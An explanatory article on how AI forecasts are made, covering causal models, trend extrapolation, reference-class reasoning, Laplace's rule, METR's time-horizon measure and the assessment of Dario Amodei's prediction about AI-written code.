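# How AI Forecasts Are Made: Causal Models, Trends, the Outside View, Philosophical Argument and Authority

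## What an AI forecast claims and the five ways of reaching one

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. It is nearly as old as the field. In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass his test of conversation about 30% of the time. Since then, computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have made predictions about human-level AI that range from imminent to impossible. These forecasts were largely speculation for decades, but governments and investors now consider them when setting policy and committing capital.

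Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and forecasts of when it will arrive differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for RAND, an American policy research organisation, reviews these forecasts. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In early 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted about 2033 for a less demanding milestone. Some heads of leading AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Averaging these dates would be pointless because the forecasters were predicting different events and used different kinds of reasoning.

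### Four kinds of claim

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) count a statement about future AI as a prediction if it could turn out false and believing it would change what you expect to see. They sort predictions into four types. The first is a dated outcome, such as the claim that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000. The second is a scenario, which is conditional: if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. The third is a plan, which claims that a particular course of action would work, such as creating AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. The fourth covers general claims about the field, including claims that some approach is impossible or that most advanced AIs will behave in certain dangerous ways.

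The type of claim determines what could refute it. A prediction that something will happen by a certain date fails if the date passes and it hasn't happened. A scenario goes untested if its condition never comes about, and a plan goes untested until somebody funds it. Claims of impossibility are the easiest to refute, because a single working counterexample is enough, provided the person making the claim has specified what would count as one.

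People switch between the types without noticing. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes a scenario that begins "If this trend holds". In 2026, AI could then handle tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027, tasks that take weeks. Anyone who repeats this without the first four words turns it into a dated forecast that Anthropic never committed to.

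### How forecasters get there

Armstrong and colleagues list six methods: causal models, non-causal models, the outside view, philosophical arguments, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. They call this a loose schema and don't claim it is the only possible one. Most people call non-causal models trend extrapolation, which is a plainer name. Merging the two kinds of judgement into one method, authority, leaves five. They belong together because in both cases the listener accepts a forecast on the strength of who made it. Armstrong and colleagues separated them because they expected chief executives, journalists and physicists, however brilliant in their own fields, to do no better on AI than anyone else. But that distinction is hard to maintain when a chief executive such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei is also a former AI research scientist.

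In a causal model, the forecaster specifies what drives progress and computes the result, so changing the driver changes the forecast. The most influential one in AI is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, Cotra used estimates of the brain's computing capacity as an anchor, projected when available computing power would match it, and got a median of around 2050. The model gives an earlier date if computing is assumed to be cheaper.

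Trend extrapolation extends a measured pattern into the future without modelling what causes it. According to Anthropic, Claude models went in one year from completing software tasks that take a person an hour and a half to completing ones that take 12 hours, which is three doublings. Without accounting for chips, money or researchers, a forecaster could extend that trend for another year and get 96 hours, or more than two working weeks.

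The outside view bases a forecast on how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. Nearly all the effort goes into choosing that class. For example, productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, so someone who considers AI a similar technology will expect a long wait before it raises productivity.

Philosophical argument starts from premises about what minds, knowledge or goals are. For example, the physicist David Deutsch claims that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. His claim includes no date, though a critic can often extract something testable even from arguments like this. Someone who forecasts human-level AI in 2047 because surveyed researchers gave that date is relying on authority, whatever methods the researchers used.

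Real forecasts rarely use only one of these methods. Armstrong and colleagues find most of the five in the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Time and Chaos". Kurzweil puts biological evolution, technology and computing into one reference class, adds Moore's law (the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip), and builds a causal model that gives a time for the "Singularity", a point of runaway technological change. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the law's main support is Kurzweil's own expertise.

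On 10 March 2025, Amodei gave a more recent example of a mixed forecast in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He argued that the exponential trends behind the progress since 2019 would, in two to perhaps four years, lead to models as intelligent as Nobel laureates across many fields. He also recalled how wild early predictions about the internet had seemed. He put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent". His forecast combines a trend, a one-sentence outside view and his own authority. It helps to know which of these the forecast relies on most, because they go wrong for different reasons.

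### Medians, ranges and calibration

A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. People who repeat the date tend to forget that half of the probability lies beyond it. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance by 2029, a 50% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2070. The median is 2035, and the 80% probability range runs from 2029 to 2070. The range is lopsided, with six years before the median and 35 after it, which is normal for something that can't arrive in the past but might take very long. If the same person saw a 15% chance that AGI never comes, there would be no 90% date.

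Two forecasters can give the same median date and still disagree about much of what a planner needs to know, such as the chance that the event happens within three years. A survey median leaves out even more because it combines the views of people who disagree with one another, and question wording alone can shift it by decades.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen and the rest don't, so Amodei could be wrong about the Nobel laureates and still be well calibrated. Judging calibration requires many settled questions. Metaculus has many and a good record on them, but Sarma and colleagues caution that success on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to unprecedented events, and no expert has a track record on AGI. A forecaster can also be perfectly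 calibrated without being useful, for example by saying 50% before every coin toss.

### Turning a claim into a question that can be settled

This arithmetic works only if people can agree on whether the event happened, which can be hard, as another of Amodei's remarks from the same evening in March 2025 shows. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

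Counted from that day, the first deadline fell between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the second on 10 March 2026. Because the second sentence uses "may", almost no outcome could prove it wrong. The first is firmer, but Amodei did not specify whose code he meant or what counts as AI writing it.

Whether the forecast came true depends first on whose code it covered. Fortune (2025) reported the remark that week as a forecast about all code, and The Information still described it that way in September, when the time had run out. Read that way, the forecast almost certainly failed by a wide margin. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in the journal *Science*, used a classifier to detect AI-generated functions in more than 30 million submissions to GitHub, a site where many developers keep their code. It estimated that AI generated 29% of Python functions in the United States.

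Other counts vary widely. Google put AI's share of its own new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), while the industry-wide share remained unmeasured. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) reports that developers openly credited an AI in 5.32% of changes to widely used open-source software in July 2026. The share of changes made with AI is at least that high, and probably much higher.

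On a more charitable reading, Amodei meant only code written at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, assessed that version of the claim in October 2025, a month after the latest date he had predicted. It estimated that AI was writing around 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged, meaning lines that engineers had accepted into a shared code base. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting all useful code, including scripts that are run only once, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. These are rough estimates, pieced together from public remarks and private conversations with staff. Amodei said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and then, when the interviewer checked, said it was true "on many teams".

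The definition of "written by AI" matters just as much. Anthropic later explained that its leaders' figure of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, whereas Claude's share of lines merged to production in May 2026 was above 80%. The second figure is also imprecise, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines are auto-generated code that no human typed.

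The total amount of code can also grow. If an engineer keeps writing 1,000 lines a week by hand while an AI adds 9,000 lines of small tools that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of the engineer's work.

The forecast also had a deadline. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits Amodei's remark, which had been saved for a year in the expectation that it would look laughable, and concludes on a hunch that 90% of new lines might well be AI-generated by March 2026. Anthropic gave a firmer figure in October 2026, stating in the prospectus for its share offering that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, a full year after the outer deadline. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which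 could be a line, an edit or a bundle of changes, or give a figure for how much of the code goes into use without human retouching. Claude's share may have risen between May and September, the measure may have changed, or both.

People could have bet on a more precise version of the claim, such as whether AI wrote at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code in the month before 10 September 2025, by the company's published count. This version specifies a quantity, a body of code, a date and a source for settling the bet. The best available answer is no. If the question covered lines that were "useful at all" instead of "merged", the answer would be maybe. Anyone rewriting a claim can unfairly word it to favor either answer. Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable testable version, even though the claim's author may disown it.

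In a post, Redwood Research tried to reconstruct the probabilities that Amodei had left out of his prediction. If "three to six months" implies a median of about four and a half months, he was giving success within six months something like 65%, and failure 35%. A common way to compare two forecasters is to take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. The prediction failed, so Amodei would trail a rival who had given failure 80% by log₂(0.80 / 0.35), or about 1.2 bits. The post's author, who had expected the prediction to fail, claimed a lead of a little over one bit. This is a small penalty, equivalent to evidence of roughly two to one in the rival's favour, and it rests on a guess about what Amodei had in mind.

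### Capability, deployment and social change

By early 2026 Amodei was playing down the milestone, telling the podcaster Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that it had happened "at least at some places" but was "a very weak criterion". People had taken him to mean that companies would stop needing 90% of their software engineers. He instead described a sequence in which AI writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them, then does 90% of an engineer's whole job, then all of the job as it exists today. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only at a later stage.

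Sarma and colleagues have a more general version of that ladder, with three stages. In the first, an AI system has a capability, probably inside the company that developed it. In the second, people have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working. In the third, it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or the balance between states. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right.

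In coding, the stages can be far apart. The study that put AI's share of American Python functions at 29% also estimated that this had raised developers' output, measured in online contributions, by only 3.6%. How long the gaps will last must be forecast separately. The example of electricity suggests they would last decades. But companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues allow that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

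Asking each forecaster for a date for the other's event shows whether the 2030 and 2045 forecasts conflict. If the researcher expects large effects on jobs by 2032, the two do disagree, and the dispute is about how fast AI spreads. Sarma and colleagues report that even people who agree on the definition, have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing.

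## The outside view and how to use comparable cases

An outside view sets aside the details of the case, so forecasters who disagree about what the latest AI results mean might still agree on how comparable projects and technologies turned out.

The standard example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about other teams that had reached the same point. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished and that the others had needed another seven to ten years. A few minutes earlier, Fox's estimate had been as optimistic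 as everyone else's. Kahneman writes in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the team debated this briefly and carried on. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's way of estimating the "inside view" and Fox's second answer the "outside view". In 1979 they described the planning fallacy, the tendency to promise more than a project delivers. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed overoptimistic forecasts on the inside view, arguing that decision makers treat each problem as unique and "neglect the statistics of the past in evaluating current plans".

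### The procedure

The forecaster picks a reference class, which for Kahneman was teams writing a new curriculum from scratch, and then finds how outcomes in that class were distributed, including the failures. If 60 of every 100 teams finished, and their finishing times were spread evenly between seven and ten years, then it took about nine and a half years for half of all teams to finish, because 50 of the 60 finishers were done by then. Counting only the teams that finished would give a median of eight and a half years.

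Then the forecaster places the case within the distribution. Fox rated Kahneman's team as below average, though not by much, so its forecast should have been slightly worse than the record of the class. Any further adjustment needs specific evidence. In Kahneman's example, you guess the height of a woman in New York by starting from the average for women in the city, and you raise the guess if you learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. Forecasters should adjust sparingly because almost every team can find reasons why it will do better than the others, as the teams Fox remembered presumably did.

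Kahneman doesn't treat the textbook as evidence that the method works. He calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke", and Fox was recalling cases from memory. Experiments on everyday tasks provide better evidence, which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky summarises in a 2010 post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. In one, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who just gave a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the detailed planning made the forecasts worse. In another, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said, if asked, that they usually finished such work.

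Planners of large construction projects have adopted the method too. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting in 2005, and planners first applied it to a tram line in Edinburgh. The review warned that the promoters might have underestimated the costs. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a final cost of £776 million, according to the encyclopedia article *Reference class forecasting*. This is only one case, and a warning that a tram will cost more than planned is fairly likely to be right anyway. The stronger argument for the method is that overruns are so common. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a large sample of public and private projects, many of which still fell short despite better management tools.

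All these tasks have precedents, which AGI lacks. People had already finished many essays and tram lines, and the forecaster could look up how long they took.

### When the only record is failure

If nobody has yet built AGI, the most direct record is a run of years without success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for how confident someone who knew nothing about astronomy should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. The same mathematics applies to a run of failures.

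Suppose the chance of success in the first year of trying is 1/c. In the simplest version of the model, after n failed years the chance for the next year has dropped to 1/(c + n). The chance of failing again is then (c + n − 1)/(c + n), the chance of failing in the year after that is (c + n)/(c + n + 1), and so on. Multiply these over m years and nearly everything cancels:

chance of no success in the next m years = (c + n − 1) / (c + n + m − 1)

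Laplace's rule sets c at 2. It represents someone who knows so little that every possible success rate, from 0% to 100%, seems equally likely, which gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 there had been 70 years without success. For the next ten years, the formula gives a 71/81 chance of continued failure and about a 12% chance of success.

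Someone could object that the serious attempt began only in 2012, when deep neural networks started winning image-recognition contests. That leaves 14 failed years and raises the chance of success by 2036 to 40%. If we go back to 1956 but set c at 300, because ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year, the chance falls to under 3%. The three answers use the same facts about AI. The starting date hardly matters when c is 300. Moving it to 2012 raises the chance only to about 3%, because a person who expected a long wait to begin with learns little from a few decades of failure.

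*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in detail against using Laplace's rule to forecast AGI. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Under Laplace's rule, someone in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of what counts as one attempt, and counting each month rather than each year raises the ten-year chance to 99%. Seventy years of failure only partly correct the excess optimism of 1956, so today's forecast is still too optimistic.

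To fix this, Davidson chooses the first-year chance by looking at four other reference classes, which is why he calls the result "semi-informative".

| Reference class | First-year chance of AGI | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
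| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years, then lowered his conservative estimate because the list leaves out fields that failed. The class of technologies under development in 2020 is a check on the reasoning, which would be flawed if it implied that several world-changing inventions would arrive every decade. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least, a trade-off that recurs throughout this method. Davidson settled on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and he calls all four arguments fairly weak.

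### Counting attempts in researchers or computing

Counting each calendar year as one attempt gives 1960, when the field was tiny, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore also defined an attempt as a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have put into AI, or as a 1% increase in the computing used to develop the largest AI system so far. Using percentages reflects a belief that the effort needed is uncertain by many factors of ten, and that each doubling of effort brings a similar amount of progress.

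These definitions raise the forecast because research and computing have been growing fast. Davidson estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so AI was making attempts faster than a typical field. Computing was growing even faster. Its price had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion since 1956, and he assumed that by 2036 it would fall by another factor of 100 and a company would spend between $100 million and $100 billion on the largest training run. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he measured attempts in years, 8% when he measured them in researchers' work and 15% when he measured them in computing.

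He gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30%, left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then adjusted the weights because AGI had not arrived by 2020. This gave a probability of AGI of about 8% by 2036, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible, and about 20% by 2100. In most of his variations, the failures so far are not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. You would get below about 5% by 2036 only if you had believed, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

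Davidson describes the forecast as suitable for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on the amount of research, the amount of computing and whether AGI existed. It therefore ignores what AI systems short of AGI can do. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term numbers too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Models now complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, so including evidence about their abilities would more plausibly raise the estimate. Either way, 8% was meant as a starting point, and it is a poor final forecast for anyone who knows what current systems can do.

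### Another great acceleration, or another electricity

Other outside views of AI are about its effect on the economy. Two of the best known rely on history and reach nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady exponential growth. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years. The industrial economy has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world was still approaching when he wrote. He added an earlier period in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Each new period grew between about 140 and 250 times faster than the one before.

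If another transition resembles the earlier ones, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, which is the 6.3-year doubling time divided by each of the three past speed-ups. Hanson thought this might happen within a century and suggested computers replacing most human labor as a possible cause. He acknowledged that this sounded fantastic, but noted that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand.

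The precision is misleading, as Hanson's own alternatives show. He also fitted the same 54 data points with a sum of four exponential terms, with almost the same average error (1.8% instead of 1.7%). That version puts the next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. The dates are even less reliable. His preferred model puts the next transition in 1976, 1996 or 2072 if the length of a period is measured one way, and in 2067, 2075 or 2120 if it is measured another way.

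Hanson tested his models on older data, which few forecasters of this kind do. Using only figures up to 1900, the four-term version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold, mostly because it placed the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method is better at predicting growth rates than timing. But the test covers growth within a transition already under way, so it is little evidence of whether another will come. In another version of the abstract, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new period of growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds support in the long record for a possible acceleration, but adds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-term trend.

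Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use a different reference class in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Much like Sarma and colleagues, they separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from the slower change in how people and organisations work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity, so productivity took decades to rise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or managers insist on caution.

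The rapid uptake of chatbots is only weak evidence against their view, since trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one. AI's large share of American Python code came with a small rise in output, which fits their view well.

The two histories rest on different views of what AI is. Electricity was a tool, and its spread depended on how fast people could learn to use it. Hanson's next period begins when machines replace most of the people, including those who would otherwise have to learn to use the new technology. If AI systems can redesign the workplace themselves, the decades that factories took to adapt to electricity are a poor guide. But if people still have to approve, supervise and take responsibility for each change, electricity looks like the better comparison. We can't use historical data to settle which view is right, because no earlier technology could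 plausibly have redesigned the workplace itself.

### Would the pattern survive a different history?

In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues proposed testing such patterns by imagining that history had gone slightly differently, in ways that seem realistic, and checking whether the pattern would still hold. Armstrong had explained this "counterfactual resiliency" test at greater length in a 2012 post, *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*. A pattern is doubtful if a small change in the past would alter its prediction but not what actually happens, or the reverse.

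Hanson's series does badly on this test. A different climate could have kept people hunting for much longer, or more nutritious wild crops could have led them to farm earlier. The industrial revolution might have started in ancient Greece, or come late to a Europe without large coal reserves. Each change would shift the predicted date of the next acceleration, though it's hard to see why something like the number of easily domesticated animals should affect when engineers build AI. Armstrong also ran the test the other way. If human brains had been easier to preserve and slice, engineers might have copied one into a computer decades ago, but the growth record up to that point, and so the prediction, would have been the same.

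He then looked for a change to history that would reliably have stopped Moore's law and couldn't find one. Transistor counts would probably have kept doubling even if a major chip company had failed early or nobody had thought of a particular design. Armstrong and colleagues found only one thing that the trend plausibly depended on, a free market.

Readers of the 2012 post raised good objections. One argued that the alternative history was less realistic than it looked, because ancient Greece lacked the cheap coal and commercial institutions that made steam engines worth building. The same reader also pointed out that an industrial revolution 2,000 years earlier would shorten the gap between the start of farming and industry from about 12,000 years to 10,000, which might move Hanson's forecast by only a decade. Another thought the test was just a roundabout way of counting cases, of which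 Hanson had four, while Moore's law had about 25 doublings.

Moore's law passed the test, but Armstrong acknowledged that nobody really knew what caused it, so he had no knowledge he could use to break it. A pattern can therefore pass because it is robust or because the person testing it knows too little. A failure is more informative because it shows which accidents of history a forecast depends on. People can then argue about those accidents, but doing so requires reasoning about causes, which the outside view was supposed to avoid.

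### The dispute over which class to use

In an email discussion with Hanson in October 2005, Yudkowsky said that no past situation was similar enough to AI for an outside view. He thought the method needed cases that were close to independent draws from the same source. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that useful comparisons don't have to meet such a strict standard. He then proposed past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events as a reference class for Yudkowsky's own claim. Yudkowsky answered that the outside view had worked for Kahneman's textbook because the reference class was obvious.

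By 2010 Yudkowsky was using the term "reference class tennis" for disputes that arise when the right reference class isn't obvious. Hanson grouped AI with farming and industry. Another writer on the same forum grouped belief in a coming technological "Singularity" with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and would conclude that people who expect things to go on roughly as before end up looking absurdly cautious. Whatever happens with AI, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their example.

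His more important point is that the evidence for the outside view comes from cases with many similar precedents. A student's next essay, for example, is much like the ones the student has already written. The experiments on essays and shopping show that in such cases it works better to use the record and ignore the student's reasons why this time will be different. They don't show that someone with only four very different growth periods to go on should ignore arguments about how AI works.

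Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the argument there. He said he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and his replies had gone well beyond that one projection. He saw inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. An outside view relies on features that are easy to observe and widely known to be useful, while an inside view relies on longer chains of reasoning about hidden ones like "intelligence" or "self-improvement". He wanted to know how well those concepts had served others who used them. That is a fair question for Yudkowsky, who preferred to reason from causes to "weak, vague predictions" and had no track record of such predictions about AI either.

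Yudkowsky is right that the experiments don't carry over to AGI. That means past cases deserve less weight and can't overrule other evidence, but it doesn't make them useless.

Daniel Kokotajlo thought the term "outside view" had become part of the problem, because it extended the good reputation that reference classes had earned in forecasting research to methods that hadn't earned it. His *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, lists things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias by gut feeling, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Cotra's Biological Anchors model appears both on this list and on his list of things people call an inside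 view.

He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method instead. He said a reference class needs a decent number of closely similar cases, and anything looser is an analogy. By that standard, Hanson's growth periods and Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity are both analogies. They can still be informative, but neither has the kind of record Fox had for textbook teams, and neither supports a precise probability.

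When no single class is good enough, Davidson advises using several, working out what each implies, and weighting them by relevance and data quality. In his table, the values derived from just one class, ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, range from 1/3000 to 1/50, which changes the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 0.5% to 12%. A forecaster who reports only their favorite class hides that spread. Choosing the classes before working out what they imply also makes it harder to pick one because of the answer it gives.

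The results shouldn't always be averaged into a single number. If a planner thinks Hanson's comparison has a 10% chance of being the right one and electricity a 90% chance, the forecast is a 90% chance that AI takes decades to change the economy and a 10% chance of a change so fast that there would be little time to prepare once it began. Averaging the two would give a forecast of moderately fast growth, which neither comparison predicts.

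## Extending a trend

A forecaster who has measurements of AI itself can plot them against time, draw a line through them and extend it, without needing to find a comparable technology. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as what people can still do when they don't understand the causes well enough to model them, which is often the case outside the hard sciences.

Before drawing a trend line, the forecaster must choose a measure with several years of history and room left to grow, a scale on which the past looks straight, and the years to include. Extending the line is then arithmetic. Stating the uncertainty is harder, because statistical software measures how much the points scatter around the line, but not the chance that the forecaster picked the wrong years or that the pattern is about to end.

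### Choosing a scale

Many quantities in computing grow by a roughly constant percentage each year. On an ordinary chart, they look flat for a long time and then shoot upwards, which makes the curve hard to extend by eye. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

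Percentage scores need a different scale because they can't pass 100%. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a mathematics test one year and 73% the next. A straight line through these scores reaches 96% a year later and 119% the year after that. Forecasters often plot the log-odds instead, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0 and a score of 73% has log-odds of about 1, so a straight line continues to 2 and 3, or scores of about 88% and 95%.

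Using this scale means assuming that going from 88% to 95% is as big a step as going from 5% to 12%. If the answer key is wrong for one question in twenty, scores will stall near 95% even if the trend line keeps rising.

### Moore's law and Kurzweil's decade

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components engineers could economically put on a chip had doubled about every year since 1959. He extended the trend for ten more years, predicting a rise from about 60 components to 65,000, and was roughly right. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry stayed close to that pace for decades. Armstrong and colleagues call Moore's law "a highly successful non-causal model".

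Anyone who had kept Moore's original rate after 1975 would have been right that growth was exponential but would have overestimated the 1985 figure by a factor of 32. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a number by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

Forecasters also can't tell from a count of components what people will do with them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil used the growth of computing power to predict everyday life in 2009. For example, he expected people to dictate most of their text. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess 172 of his statements about 2009, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Kurzweil gave himself 86% in his own review.

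Armstrong and colleagues rightly thought the volunteers' result surprisingly good, since a detailed prediction about life ten years ahead starts with much less than a 50% chance of being right. They also thought Kurzweil's assessment of his own predictions was so inaccurate that it cast some doubt on his later ones. Chips kept improving throughout the decade, so many of the misses presumably came from predicting which products people would want once computing was cheap.

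### How METR measures a time horizon

For a long time, AI capability had no measure comparable to a component count. Tests were replaced as models mastered them, and a score on one couldn't be compared with a score on the next. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed measuring models in units of human working time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time human experts take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

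Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how the measurement works. The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 software tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, each with written instructions and a program that marks the result. METR recruited software engineers, timed their attempts, typically about four per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used a value supplied by an expert.

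Each AI model then attempts the tasks on its own, several times over. METR ignores how long the model takes and records only whether it succeeds. It fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The left side is the log-odds from before. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds drop each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β.

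If β is 0.7 and a model has a two-hour horizon, its chance of success is about 67% on one-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks, and it reaches 80% on tasks of around half an hour. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can be relied on to finish two hours of work. It also doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

METR then plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. In March 2025, this gave a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it found the exponential growth in the data rather than building it into the method.

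The curve fitted to a single model is less of an empirical finding. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compared METR's curve with one on which the chance of success halves each time the human solving time rises by a fixed amount. Both curves produced similar model rankings and horizons. The paper describes METR's curve as a convenient form, not an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down as problems get harder.

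The choice matters more for the 80% horizon, which people often quote as the practical figure. METR (2026) warned that this horizon isn't an independent estimate, because a two-parameter curve can't fit the easy and hard ends separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can go down.

### From five hours to the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who built the Biological Anchors model and now works at METR, published a forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Seven weeks later she reviewed it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which lists Claude Opus 4.5 as the best model at the time of the forecast, with a horizon of about five hours.

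A year of growth multiplies the horizon by 2 to the power of 12/d, where d is the doubling time in months. A five-hour horizon therefore grows to about 16 hours if the doubling time is seven months, 40 hours if it is four months, and 50 hours if it is 3.6 months. Cotra started from the long-run pace of a little under two doublings a year, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th was around 40.

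Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, half of Cotra's median forecast. Even if the time horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow from 12 hours in February to 32 by December. Cotra now called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that agents' time horizon on tasks of this kind would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

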